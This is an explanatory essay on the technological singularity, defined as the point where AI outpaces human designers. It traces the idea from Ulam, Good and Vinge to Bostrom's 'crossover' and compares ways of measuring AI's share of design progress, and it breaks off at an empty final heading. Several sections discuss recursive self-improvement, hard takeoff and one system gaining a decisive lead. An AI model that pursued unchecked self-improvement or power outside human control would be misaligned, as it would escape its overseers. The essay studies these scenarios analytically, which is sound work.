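# The technological singularity as the point where AI outpaces human designers, and how that point would be measured

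## Where the idea of a technological singularity comes from

On one definition, the technological singularity is the point at which artificial intelligence (AI) creates the next generation of technology faster than human designers do. At a hypothetical computer chip company, engineers working alone could make each year's chip 10% faster than the last. The company's AI design software, working alone, could manage a gain of 2% this year, 4% next year, 8% the year after and 16% the year after that. The software would become the faster designer between the third year and the fourth.

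The crossing would still have happened if the software's rate stayed at 16% forever, so it doesn't require anything to become infinite. The word "singularity" suggests something more extreme, partly because mathematicians use it for points where a quantity becomes infinite, and partly because the writers who made the term popular were mostly predicting a great acceleration. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, counted nine meanings in the literature. Only one of them involves infinite progress in a finite time, and Sandberg found few people, if any, who thought it plausible. Some readers had nonetheless dismissed the whole subject as unphysical because of the name.

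### From an obituary to a forecast

One of the earliest uses of "singularity" for a turning point in history comes from an obituary of the mathematician John von Neumann, who died in February 1957. In *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, his friend Stanislaw Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation with him about how technology and ways of living were changing ever faster, as though history were nearing "some essential singularity" past which human life could not go on in its familiar form. Ulam was summarizing the conversation and did not mark any of the words as von Neumann's own. He did not define the term or mention thinking machines, and was describing the speed of change in general.

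Irving John Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs, introduced thinking machines to the idea. Good (1959), in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, wrote that people could put a good enough machine to work on designing a better one, that an "explosion" would follow, and that machines would then take over the problems of science and technology. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, gave the argument the form people still quote. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the cleverest human at every intellectual activity, and called it "the last invention that man need ever make". Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, he argued, such a machine could design better machines than people can, its successors could presumably do better again, and an "intelligence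 explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.

Good thought the explosion unquestionable, but his argument doesn't justify that certainty. His definition guarantees that the machine designs better than people, but not that each improvement makes the next one big enough, or quick enough, to keep the process going. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), called the missing quantity the return on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much ability a system gains by using its existing ability to improve itself. However capable the first machine is, the process peters out if every further gain takes exponentially more effort than the one before.

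The popular sense of the term comes from Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, who spoke at a NASA-sponsored symposium in March 1993. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) predicted that technology would produce greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. AI was one of four routes he described. In the other three, large computer networks might "wake up", people might become superhuman by linking themselves closely to computers, or biologists might improve the human brain. Whichever came first, Vinge expected a break at which "our models must be discarded". He noted that von Neumann, in Ulam's account, seemed to be thinking of ordinary progress, whereas Vinge considered superhuman intellect the essence of the singularity.

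Vinge expected rapid change because of an analogy with evolution. Animals adapt, but often no faster than natural selection, because each trial has to happen in the world. People can run trials in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. A mind that ran them faster still would open a similar gap over people. Vinge also described what would happen if the singularity never came. Hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s because nobody had managed to automate the increasingly complex design work needed to improve it. In this passage, which gets less attention than his forecast, the singularity depends on whether machines can take over design.

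Twelve years later, in his conference notes *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, Vinge (2005) explained that by "singularity" he meant a place where some regularity is lost, "not necessarily a place where anything becomes infinite". He also left open how fast the transition would be. A "soft takeoff" would take years, and people might disagree about when it began and ended, while a "hard takeoff" might take less than 100 hours.

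The inventor Ray Kurzweil relied mainly on the historical record as evidence. *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) contrasts an "intuitive linear" view of the future, in which the coming decades bring as much change as past ones, with a "historical exponential" view, in which each stage of technology supplies the tools for the next and the pace keeps multiplying. Kurzweil estimated that the rate of progress doubles every decade, so that people would see a century of progress, at the 2001 pace, in only 25 years. This holds if the first ten years run at twice the 2001 pace, the next ten at four times and the last five at eight times (20 + 40 + 40 = 100). If the rate rose smoothly, doubling once a decade, 25 years would yield about 67 years' worth. Continuing the stepwise doubling to the end of the century gives roughly 20,000 years of progress, the figure Kurzweil gave.

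Kurzweil described the singularity as "a rupture in the fabric of human history", but made clear that it is a rupture only from the perspective of people today. The growth rates, though enormous, stay finite. He also simplified the history slightly, printing Ulam's summary as a quotation from von Neumann and summing up Good's intelligence explosion as intelligent machines designing their next generation without human intervention.

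### Three schools

By the 2000s people were using "singularity" for several theses. In a September 2007 essay, Yudkowsky separated three schools of thought, each with a modest core claim and a strong one (MIRI, 2007).

The core claim of accelerating change, Kurzweil's school, is that technological change feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change is coming. In its strong form, the school holds that this trend follows curves smooth enough for forecasters to predict roughly when particular technologies, including AI, will arrive.

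Vinge's school, the event horizon, holds that people can predict the future only up to a point. Human brains have produced all the progress so far, and once something smarter contributes, the future will become strange in a new way. The strong form of this view holds that nobody can predict that future at all. To know where the chess computer Deep Blue would move, a person would have to play chess at its level, and to know what a superhuman mind would do in the world, a person would have to be as intelligent as that mind.

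The intelligence explosion school, which includes Good and Yudkowsky, is based on a feedback loop. Technology comes from intelligence, so a technology that improves intelligence improves its own source. The strong claim is that each improvement leads, on average, to more than one further improvement of similar size, so intelligence surges far beyond the human level before it reaches physical limits.

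Yudkowsky complained that people mixed the three ideas together. Their core claims support one another, but their strong versions conflict. Suppose someone forecasts the year 2099 by extending Moore's law (the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip) past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. This contradicts the strong event horizon, which rules out such forecasts, and the strong intelligence explosion, in which faster minds would push progress above the old trend. The founding texts don't fit neatly into these categories. Vinge, whom Yudkowsky associates with the limit on prediction, also described an "intellectual runaway" in the 1993 essay and at one point called it the essence of the singularity. Good, who represents the feedback loop, also raised the limit on prediction when he asked of the later machines, "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?"

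### A change in who does the designing

The definition that compares rates of design belongs to none of the three schools, but it draws on Good's premise that designing machines is an intellectual activity, which a machine might therefore do better than a person. In the abstract of his 1965 paper, Good concluded without qualification that later machines "will all be designed by ultra-intelligent machines". That claim is about who does the designing, and it leaves open whether an intelligence explosion follows.

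MIRI's later *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* separates the two steps. It first imagines a machine that surpasses humans at designing artificial intelligences. That machine could then improve its own intelligence "faster and better than humans can", and a feedback loop might carry it far beyond any human. A useful name for the turning point is the crossover, a term the philosopher Nick Bostrom made familiar. After the crossover, AI rather than people drives most of the improvement in the next generation of a technology.

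A crossover does not require acceleration. Sandberg described a model he called linear takeover, in which one kind of growth overtakes another. If human intelligence stays fixed at 100 on some scale, and machine intelligence starts at 20 and gains a steady 10 points a year, the machines draw level in year eight. The model compares levels of intelligence, whereas the definition compares rates of design, but both involve one curve crossing another. The event might still feel sudden to an observer, because people notice differences near the human level much more readily than differences far below it.

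A crossover also doesn't have to make forecasts fail. Vinge and Kurzweil both described an earlier change of designer, when human invention overtook biological evolution as the main source of new capabilities. That change transformed the world, but it took many thousands of years, and no quantity became infinite.

### Level, rate and acceleration

Arguments about the singularity often confuse how good a technology is with how fast it is improving. The level is how good it is now, such as a chip's score of 100 on a speed test. The rate is how much the level changes in a given time, such as 10 points a year. Acceleration is a change in the rate. If the chip gained 10 points last year, a gain of 15 this year is acceleration, while another gain of 10 is improvement at the same rate.

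Three patterns of growth recur in the literature. In linear growth, the level rises by the same amount each year. In exponential growth, it rises by the same percentage each year, so the yearly amount increases. In faster-than-exponential growth, the percentage also increases. In the table, each pattern starts at 100 and rises by 10 in the first year. In the last column, the growth percentage doubles every year, from 10% to 20%, 40% and 80%.

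| Year | Linear | Exponential | Faster than exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 110 | 110 | 110 |
| 2 | 120 | 121 | 132 |
| 3 | 130 | 133 | 185 |
| 4 | 140 | 146 | 333 |

After one year nobody could tell the three patterns apart, and after four years the linear and exponential columns differ by only 6 points. Real measurements have errors, so a few years of data may not show which pattern a technology follows.

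In mathematics, a curve has a finite-time singularity if it passes every finite level before a fixed date. Only some faster-than-exponential curves do this. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a mathematical study of feedback in AI development, distinguishes them from curves that outgrow every exponential but remain finite at every date. A crossover, where AI outpaces human designers, can occur on either kind of curve or on a straight line.

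### AI research and the loop

Good's argument is strongest when machines are designing AI itself. AI research, which the companies usually call AI R&D, is the work of building better AI systems, including the engineering, experiments and training. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) divide it into four activities. Researchers come up with ideas and decide which to pursue. They design experiments, which means writing and debugging code and collecting or generating data. They run the experiments, sometimes by pressing a button and sometimes by spreading a large training run over many machines and watching for signs of failure. Then they analyse the results, which suggest new ideas.

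Researchers can use AI at any of these points, and to very different degrees. A researcher might use it only to suggest hypotheses, or a company might run teams of artificial researchers that carry out the whole sequence. Chan and colleagues add that the work may change as well, with people spending more time checking whether experiments were designed and run correctly. The four activities are therefore not a fixed list of jobs for AI to take over one by one.

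Recursive self-improvement is the process in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, which then help to build better ones still. Writers on the subject apply the term to more than a program rewriting its own code. Yudkowsky's examples include an AI that writes its successor, one that builds a better chip factory and one that earns money to buy more computer time. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* extends the term to cases where people still do almost all of the work, and to cases where the gains soon fizzle out. By that definition, the process began years ago, since researchers were using AI to find better methods of training neural networks in 2016 and a more efficient way to multiply matrices in 2022. A crossover within this process happens only when AI contributes more to the improvement than people do.

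The speed of such a loop depends on how much each turn adds and how long each turn takes, which is called its generation time. Yudkowsky illustrated this with the first man-made self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago on 2 December 1942. In a reactor, neutrons split atoms, which release more neutrons that can split more atoms. The reaction grows if each neutron leads on average to more than one successor, and dies away if it leads to fewer. Fermi's pile had a ratio of 1.0006, and its activity doubled every two minutes. That was slow enough to control only because about 0.6% of the neutrons came out late, which lengthened the average turn. If the prompt neutrons, which are released almost immediately, had reached the same ratio on their own, the activity would have doubled every tenth of a second, 1,200 times as fast, with the same gain per turn.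 Yudkowsky did not offer the pile as evidence about AI, since a chain reaction involves no intelligence. The example shows only that we can't tell how fast a loop will run just from knowing that it has closed.

People who agree that the loop exists still disagree about how much it matters. According to CSET, a Georgetown University research centre that held a workshop on the subject in July 2025, some observers see the growing use of AI inside the leading companies as evidence that fully automated AI research is on its way. Others see it as a mundane extension of existing software tools. On the second view, an AI agent that writes training code would be something like a compiler, which turns a programmer's instructions into machine code. Compilers took over work that programmers once did by hand, but programmers remained the designers.

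## What it means for AI to outpace human designers

At the hypothetical chip company, the engineers and the design software worked separately, so their rates were easy to compare. At a real company, engineers choose what to build and software turns parts of the plan into circuits, producing a single chip with a single test score. Judging whether AI has outpaced the engineers then requires dividing credit for the chip's performance between them, and several reasonable ways of doing so give different answers.

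### Bostrom's crossover

In chapter 4 of *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom introduced the crossover, the point at which a machine's further improvement becomes "mainly driven by the system's own actions" (quoted by Katja Grace in *Superintelligence 6*, a 2014 post for an online reading group on the book). His diagram shows a machine's intelligence rising over time, with one horizontal line marking the ability of a typical adult with the tools of the day and a much higher one marking the combined ability of humanity. The crossover lies somewhere above the typical adult's line. Bostrom allowed that the change might be gradual, with the machine beating its human researchers at more and more of the tasks involved.

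Behind the diagram is a simple equation:

rate of improvement = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

A machine's intelligence grows at a rate equal to optimization power divided by recalcitrance. Optimization power is the design effort going into the machine, weighted by the quality of that effort, and recalcitrance is how hard the machine is to improve. If optimization power is 30 and recalcitrance is 3, intelligence rises by 10 points a year. If recalcitrance doubles, it rises by only 5. Some of the effort comes from the machine and the rest from people, both the project's own staff and outsiders whose work the project can use, such as chip makers and academics. The crossover comes when the machine's effort exceeds everyone else's combined.

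Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, a critique of Bostrom's argument, wrote this split as a formula. The machine contributes αI, an effort proportional to its intelligence I, while people contribute a fixed amount β, and k stands for recalcitrance:

dI/dt = (αI + β) ÷ k

The crossover comes when the machine's effort, αI, equals the people's effort, β. If α is 0.5 and β is 20, that happens at an intelligence of 40, where each supplies 20 units of effort. Recalcitrance divides both contributions equally, so it affects how fast the machine improves but not the intelligence at which the crossover comes.

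Benthall pointed out that Bostrom gave no units for intelligence, effort or recalcitrance. Bostrom had described the equation as qualitative, which may be enough to explain a feedback loop, but the lack of units is a serious problem for locating a crossover. To weight an hour of design work by its quality, we would have to know how much improvement the hour brings, and that improvement is what we are trying to divide between the machine and the people.

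To avoid some of the ambiguity, Grace proposed defining the crossover as the point at which "the inputs to a project are mostly its own outputs". Her example was Google. Suppose its employees spend about 0.5% of their working hours searching, and the company makes its search engine 10% faster to use. This would save them 0.05% of their time, so Google would make its next improvement about 1.0005 times as fast, and the feedback would be negligible. If Google also organized its employees' thoughts, drove their cars and arranged their meals, and improved all of those services by 10% at once, the employees might become nearly 10% more productive, in which case Google would have reached the crossover.

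Grace's wording is easier to apply, but it changes the meaning. A machine that drives its own improvement sounds like a designer, whereas in the imaginary Google, people still do the designing with very good tools. One of the main differences between tests for the crossover is whether an indispensable tool should count.

In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers built on Good's premise that a machine more intelligent than people would be better at designing machines. If people designed the first such machine, it could therefore design one more intelligent than itself. The argument assumes that intelligence can be compared across very different systems. Chalmers adopted this assumption for simplicity and acknowledged that others might reject it.

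Chalmers's premise concerns the quality of the designs, not the time they take. A machine that could design a chip beyond any engineer's ability, but needed fifty years to finish it, would satisfy the premise but contribute nothing to the chips released each year until then. Chalmers treated growth in intelligence and growth in speed as logically independent. The premise also concerns only what a machine is capable of, so it could hold for years while people chose not to use the machine for design. Chalmers listed this possibility among the "defeaters" that might stop an intelligence explosion. A definition based on rates must therefore account for speed and actual use as well as ability.

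### Three tests

To define "outpace" precisely, we can choose a technology, a scale for scoring it, and a date. Let H be the number of points a year that people working alone would add to the technology's score at that date, A the number that AI working alone would add, and B the number they add when working together.

By the side-by-side test, AI has outpaced human designers if A, the speed of progress by AI alone, is greater than H, the speed of progress by humans alone. This is the most literal reading of the definition, but it is also the hardest to test, because almost every laboratory has people and the leading companies now use AI in theirs. Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress, argued on the blog Planned Obsolescence that even the point when AI can first make any progress by itself will be hard to notice, because no company would bother to hand its research over to systems that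 could barely do it.

By the removal test, AI has outpaced human designers if taking it away would more than halve the rate of progress. If B is the actual rate and H is the human-only rate, this means that B ÷ H, the progress multiplier, is above 2. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) defines the multiplier for AI research by comparing how fast a leading AI company would improve its algorithms with and without using AI. If one week of work with AI achieves as much as five weeks without it, the multiplier is 5. The definition rules out any large increase in computing power in either case, so that the multiplier doesn't include progress due to extra computers.

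AI has outpaced human designers by the labour count if it does more hours of the design work than people do, or a larger share of it. This test is the easiest to apply because companies keep records of who wrote what, but it requires choosing a unit. An hour of AI work could mean an hour of a program running, or the amount of work a skilled person does in an hour, which a fast program may finish in a few seconds.

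In Bostrom's equation, the side-by-side and removal tests always give the same result because the contributions add up. B equals A + H, so B is more than twice H exactly when A is greater than H. The labour count also gives this result if an hour of AI work achieves as much as an hour of human work. The results can differ when the AI's work changes how much the humans can achieve, or the reverse, as happens in almost any real design team.

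The removal test also depends on what "without AI" means. The human-only rate is what people would achieve today without AI, which may differ from what they achieved before AI was useful. In a forecasting study, METR (2025), an organization that evaluates AI systems, used the historical rate instead, defining acceleration as a two-year period in which a year's worth of progress at the 2018–2024 pace takes four months. Suppose AI research used to advance by 10 points a year, people alone would now manage 8 because the easiest ideas are gone, and the actual rate is 18. Research is then 1.8 times as fast as it used to be, but the progress multiplier is 18 ÷ 8, or 2.25, so AI has crossed over by the removal test.

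The result of a removal test also depends on how long people have to adjust. If programmers lost their AI agents tomorrow, they would face large amounts of code that none of them had read, and progress might almost stop. After a year of hiring and relearning, they might be back to half speed. METR faced a similar problem when it defined progress in terms of computing power. It imagined a team trying to match a newer model with older algorithms and more computers, and gave the team about three months to adapt. A removal test needs a similar allowance, or the multiplier will mostly measure how disruptive the removal is.

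### Dividing a joint result

The side-by-side test and the removal test can give opposite answers. In an invented example, people working alone would improve a technology by 10 points a year, AI alone would improve it by 4, and together they improve it by 22. AI has not crossed over by the side-by-side test, since 4 is less than 10. But the progress multiplier is 22 ÷ 10, or 2.2, so AI has crossed over by the removal test.

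Even careful measurement cannot divide the 22 points into a share for AI and a share for people, because 8 of them exist only when the two work together. Removing AI would reduce the total by 12 points, or 55%, and removing the people would reduce it by 18, or 82%. These losses add up to 30 points rather than 22 because both include the same 8 points.

We can still choose a rule for dividing the 22 points between the people and AI. One such rule from game theory, the Shapley value, gives each participant the average amount they add to the total when participants join one at a time, taken over every possible order. The people add 10 points if they join first and 18 if they join second, so they receive 14. AI adds 4 points if it joins first and 12 if it joins second, so it receives 8.

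The Shapley value gives each side what it could do alone plus half of the joint surplus, here 10 + 4 for the people and 4 + 4 for AI. Both sides get the same half, so the larger share always goes to whichever is faster alone. With two participants, the Shapley value therefore always gives the same result as the side-by-side test, however large the surplus. The equal split is only a convention, so someone who prefers the removal test could object to it.

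People who have shared design work with a program have not always divided the credit this way. In the early 1980s, the computer scientist Douglas Lenat used a program called Eurisko to help design a winning fleet for a war game. He later put the credit at about 60% for himself and 40% for the program, and added that neither could have won alone. If that is right, removing either one would have meant losing, and the Shapley value would be 50% each. The 60/40 split must reflect something else, perhaps a sense of who did more of the work.

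Cotra defined "parity" as the point when removing the AIs would slow a field more than removing the people. This definition leads to the same comparison as the side-by-side test. Removing AI lowers the result by B − H and removing people lowers it by B − A, and the first is larger exactly when A is greater than H. In the example, removing the people lowers the result by 18 points and removing AI lowers it by 12, so the field is short of parity. Cotra expects people to still be better than AI at many important subtasks when AI reaches parity, because parity compares all human work with all AI work.

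Cotra placed parity between two other milestones. A field reaches "adequacy" when machines can make at least some progress without people, and "supremacy" when removing the people would speed up progress. Chess has reached supremacy, since a person helping a chess computer today can at best agree with all of its moves. In the invented example, AI is past adequacy because it would manage 4 points alone. It is still far from full automation, which Cotra defines as the point where a company could fire its whole technical staff and lose less than 25% of its speed.

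In the example, AI passes the removal test first, as it usually does when people and AI make each other more productive. If AI alone is faster than people alone, and their combined rate is at least the sum of their separate rates, then the combined rate must be more than twice that of people alone. The order can reverse if people and AI slow each other down, for instance by competing for time on the same computers. The following invented cases show the four combinations.

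| Case | People alone | AI alone | Together | Multiplier | Side-by-side test | Removal test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efforts add up, AI slower | 10 | 4 | 14 | 1.4 | Not crossed | Not crossed |
| Each helps the other | 10 | 4 | 22 | 2.2 | Not crossed | Crossed |
| Efforts add up, AI faster | 10 | 12 | 22 | 2.2 | Crossed | Crossed |
| They compete for computers | 10 | 12 | 15 | 1.5 | Crossed | Not crossed |

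The two middle rows have the same total and the same multiplier, so even a perfect measurement of the multiplier would not show whether AI working alone would be the faster designer.

The labour count can give a different result from both of the other tests. Suppose a research team works in cycles of 100 hours, with 40 hours of writing code, 10 hours of deciding what to try and 50 hours of waiting for experiments to finish. AI then starts doing the coding almost instantly. It now does 40 of the 50 hours of human work in each cycle, or 80%, so by the labour count it has outpaced the human designers. But a cycle still takes 60 hours, so progress is only about 1.7 times as fast, and the removal test requires it to be more than twice as fast. On its own, the AI would make no progress, because it can't decide what to try.

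Kokotajlo and Lifland used the same reasoning to estimate the effect of a "superhuman coder". They imagined a company running 30 times as many AI agents as it has researchers, with each agent finishing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best programmer. They guessed that this would speed up coding about a hundredfold but research as a whole only about fivefold, because experiments would still take time to run and people would still have to interpret the results and choose the next experiments. They made clear that the fivefold figure is a judgement, though the direction of the effect is much less doubtful.

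The same caution applies to counts of real output. After the AI company Anthropic reported that its contributors were merging eight times as much code a day as before AI, Thomas Kwa of METR argued in July 2026 that the increase implied an uplift, the factor by which AI raises what a researcher gets done, of more than 2. Uplift also differs from the progress multiplier, because a company whose researchers each get twice as much done may still have to wait for the same computers.

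### Tools, clients and borrowed methods

Compilers and chip-design software are difficult cases for the removal test. Removing either would cut progress by far more than half. Without chip-design software, for example, nobody could lay out a processor with billions of transistors. If these programs counted as AI, the test would imply that they outpaced human designers long ago, but hardly anyone would call a compiler a designer.

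Cotra described the same problem in farming. If farmers had to give up their machines and work like medieval peasants, yields would probably fall by well over 90%, which corresponds to a multiplier above 10. But if the people disappeared, yields would fall by 100%, because tractors don't plough fields on their own. The side-by-side test gives the natural answer here, since a tractor or a compiler produces nothing by itself. The removal test measures dependence, and people can depend completely on something that does no designing, such as electricity.

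Analysts can make the removal test usable by specifying which machines to remove. Kokotajlo and Lifland compared research with and without AI systems from after 2024, so compilers and older AI tools remain in place under both conditions. The result then depends on the cutoff date, so a multiplier means little unless readers know which systems were removed. If by 2035 everyone regards the coding agents of 2026 as ordinary software, and analysts start removing only systems from after 2034, the measured multiplier would drop even though AI was doing just as much as before.

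The side-by-side test works poorly when people only set goals. In a laboratory where the director spends one morning a month choosing a target, such as a cheaper model or a better translator, and leaves everything else to AI, AI has crossed over by a wide margin according to the labour count and the removal test. The side-by-side result depends on what the AI does when the director stops choosing targets. If it continues with the last target, it is nearly as fast as before, but if it waits for instructions, it makes no progress alone. The director would then count as the faster designer, even if they could barely improve anything without help.

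Giving the AI its target before the test begins avoids that absurd result. The test already requires a fixed scale, so the work it compares does not include choosing what to improve. Similarly, the architect of a house is whoever draws the plans, even though the client describes what they want. Cotra's definition of full automation draws a similar boundary, since it removes a company's technical staff but does not cover the managers who set the company's goals.

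Choosing which experiments to run is different from choosing a goal. Kokotajlo and Lifland divide AI research into two main parts, choosing experiments and carrying them out, and consider choosing them harder to automate. In their scenario, superhuman coders work in large teams under elite human scientists, who supply the research vision. A multiplier of 5 would put AI well past the crossover by the removal test. By the side-by-side test, whether AI had passed it would depend on how well the coders could choose experiments without the scientists, which their coding speed does not measure.

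AI systems learn from human papers and code, so an AI that improves a chip or a training program may be applying a technique that a person published years before. This makes it hard to decide where to start counting each side's contributions. Tracing every improvement back to its origin would credit people with almost everything, just as it would credit Newton with much of modern bridge design. Comparing the rates at which AI and human designers make improvements avoids this problem, because both sides start with all existing knowledge and only what they add from then on is counted.

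Even when AI and people start from the same knowledge, the result can depend on how long the test lasts. An AI that can only apply known techniques might do very well at first by working through thousands of published ideas that nobody had found time to try, but it would slow down or stop once it had used them up. If that backlog lasted three years, the AI would be ahead after one year but might be behind people after ten. Researchers also learn methods that AI discovered and keep that knowledge after losing access to the AI, so the removal test can understate how much AI has already contributed.

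### One project or a whole field

Bostrom's crossover is more demanding than any of these examples, because a single system has to contribute more to its own improvement than everyone else in the world does. Grace illustrated the difficulty with a simple model of two projects, each starting at one-tenth the size of the world and growing at the same initial rate. One provides all of its own inputs, so it is at the crossover from the start. The other gets most of its help from outside and doesn't reach the crossover until it is as large as the world.

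The economist Robin Hanson made a similar objection when he reviewed the book in 2014 on his blog, Overcoming Bias. He argued that the rest of the world is already trying as hard as it can to innovate, so it is unclear what would let one small project innovate faster than everyone else combined. Hanson thinks of intelligence as a large collection of separate skills, each of which takes work to improve, so a system that was much better at innovation in general would need better versions of thousands of them. He compared the idea to someone in the year 1000 hearing that industry was coming and involved iron and coal, then picturing a blacksmith forging an industry by himself.

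Bostrom's main answer was that a promising project attracts more effort, from its own staff and from outsiders, and that the machine's contribution then grows with its intelligence. The extra human effort would speed up the machine's improvement, but the machine would also need more intelligence to reach the crossover. In Benthall's formula, with α at 0.5, the crossover comes at an intelligence of 40 when people supply 20 units of effort. If excitement about the project triples the human effort to 60 units, the crossover rises to 120. A comment on Grace's post observed that the effort going into different projects increases all the time without any of them coming to rival the world.

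This is a strong objection to the idea that one project will suddenly pull ahead of everyone else. It is much weaker against the definition of the singularity as a crossing of rates, because that definition doesn't require any single project to outdo the rest of the world. We can compare all the AI systems working on a technology, whoever owns them, with all the people working on it. H is then what the world's human designers would achieve alone, and A is what the world's AI systems would achieve alone. One company's AI might improve another company's chips, and both would count on the same side.

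Hanson's review is compatible with this version. He found a "local explosion" implausible but accepted that smarter machines might greatly increase growth across the economy. He also compared people and software across the whole field, writing that people still produced most of the value in innovation and that software sometimes helped. That claim was about 2014, and it could stop being true without any one project taking over the world.

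If the field is treated as a whole, the crossing of rates does not show who holds power, a question that mattered to Bostrom. The owner of a single system that drives most of its own improvement may gain a large lead over everyone else. If AI drives most of the improvement across a field, the rates still cross, but the gains may be spread among many companies, and none of them need have an advantage.

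Kokotajlo, Lifland and Cotra apply their definitions to a single company, a level between one system and the whole field. A company that gave up AI while its rivals kept theirs could still read the rivals' papers and buy better chips that AI had helped to design. If every company gave up AI at once, each would get less help from these sources. The same AI systems could therefore have a multiplier of 1.8 when one company loses them and 2.5 when the whole field does, so they would fail the removal test for the company but pass it for the field.

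## Which technology and which generation the definition refers to

A comparison of all the world's AI systems with all its human designers also has to specify what they are designing. Suppose that in some future year, people working without AI would improve AI software, computer chips and everything else (cars, medicines, buildings) by 10% each. AI working without people would improve software by 30%, chips by 8% and everything else by 2%. By the side-by-side test, AI has overtaken people in software, is close in chips and is far behind in the rest.

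For technology as a whole, the answer depends on how much weight each part gets. If the three parts are weighted equally, AI's average is 13.3%, so it has crossed over. If they are weighted by spending, with software and chips each receiving a tenth of the money, AI's average is 5.4%, so it hasn't. Nobody has a neutral way to choose the weights, so saying that AI outpaces human designers means little without specifying a technology.

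### Why software could cross first

Software research can happen entirely on a computer, so an AI agent can change a program, run it, score the result and start the next attempt without waiting for anyone to build anything physical. If the change works, every copy of the program can have it the same day. DeBardeleben (2026), in the Los Alamos National Laboratory paper *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce*, argues that such fields will speed up before others because the result of one trial can feed straight into the next.

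One of DeBardeleben's examples is the problem of finding the largest possible network in which each point has a limited number of links and can reach any other point in a limited number of steps. A public table lists the largest known network for 126 combinations of the two limits. Between 1 January and 7 October 2026, contributors replaced 192 records, in 80 of the 126 cells. Reporting from earlier years is incomplete, and DeBardeleben doesn't claim that AI caused the burst of new records, but the burst shows how quickly a field can move when a computer can both propose an answer and check it exactly.

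Other research has to wait for physical work. Engineers can test a chip layout in simulation, but somebody still has to manufacture the chip. Particle accelerators have limited beam time, and a laboratory may have to prepare a specimen and pass a safety review before taking a measurement. Capable AI would probably also get better at choosing and interpreting experiments, an objection DeBardeleben considers, but reasoning can't supply a measurement that nobody has made. *Beyond the Desk*, a 2026 study of AI and physical work in science, found that scientists used AI mostly for desk work and hardly at all in the laboratory or the field.

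Software research also has a physical limit, since AI researchers need computers for their experiments. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates how well extra research labour can make up for a shortage of computing power. Labour makes up for the shortage easily in the paper's baseline model, but hardly at all in an alternative model that accounts for the growing size of experiments at the frontier. If the alternative model is right, AI might fail the removal test for years, because no amount of AI labour would double the speed of research. It could still pass the side-by-side test, because both sides have the same computers and the shortage slows them both.

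"AI software" is also more than one technology. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, describe a system that depends on two algorithms, only one of which AI helps to improve. If each uses 50 units of computing power, and AI cuts one from 50 to 1, the total falls only from 100 to 51. AI would be far ahead of people on one algorithm, but the system would be less than twice as efficient. The researchers expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, as when engineers make a finished model run faster, and less with the choice of a model's basic architecture.

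### A century of progress in a decade

Physical limits might matter less if AI supplied enough research labour. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, argue that AI would probably drive a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years. They measure AI research effort by the number of human researchers, working remotely, it would take to make the same contribution. AI reaches parity when it contributes as much as doubling the number of human researchers would.

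MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that AI research effort is growing much faster than human research effort, which grows by about 4% a year, because several trends multiply. Developers use about 4.5 times as much computing power each year for their largest training runs, and better algorithms cut the power needed for a given result to about a third each year. They estimate that if developers used these gains only to make models cheaper, the cost of running a model of a given ability would fall about tenfold a year. Prices had fallen at roughly that pace, from $20 per million tokens (word fragments) for GPT-3.5 in late 2022 to about $0.04 for a better model in early 2025. The stock of computers for running models was also growing about 2.5-fold a year, so the number of AI researchers of a given ability could grow 25-fold a year.

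A 25-fold increase is a rise of 2,400%, or 600 times the human figure of 4%. The paper's summary gives the ratio as more than 500. The ratio falls to about 80 if we compare doubling times, which are 2.6 months for AI effort and nearly 18 years for human effort. Either gap is wide enough to make total effort change abruptly. The table applies the two growth rates to a case in which AI starts with 1% as much effort as people.

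| Year | Human effort | AI effort | Total | Total compared with the year before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1 | 101 | |
| 1 | 104 | 25 | 129 | 1.3 times |
| 2 | 108 | 625 | 733 | 5.7 times |
| 3 | 112 | 15,625 | 15,737 | 21 times |

To turn effort into technology, MacAskill and Moorhouse use a standard equation from growth economics, in which S is research effort, A is the level of technology and c is a constant:

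growth rate of technology = c × S^0.75 ÷ A^2.4

The power of 0.75 reflects duplicated work, since twice as many researchers make progress only about 1.7 times as fast. Dividing by A^2.4 reflects the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. If effort grows at 4% a year, technology settles into growth of 1.25% a year. For technology to grow ten times as fast for a decade, effort would have to jump 21.5-fold at the start and then grow by 40% a year, for a total increase of roughly 600-fold. In the conservative scenario, AI effort grows fivefold a year after parity, or ten-million-fold in a decade. Under the equation, that growth produces more than 300 years of progress.

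The crossover comes slightly after parity, the point where AI contributes as much effort as people. At parity, AI doubles total effort, but the equation gives a progress multiplier of only 1.7, which fails the removal test. To pass, AI would need to contribute about one and a half times as much effort as people. If AI effort were growing 25-fold a year, it would reach that level within two months of parity.

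### Whether AI labour replaces human labour

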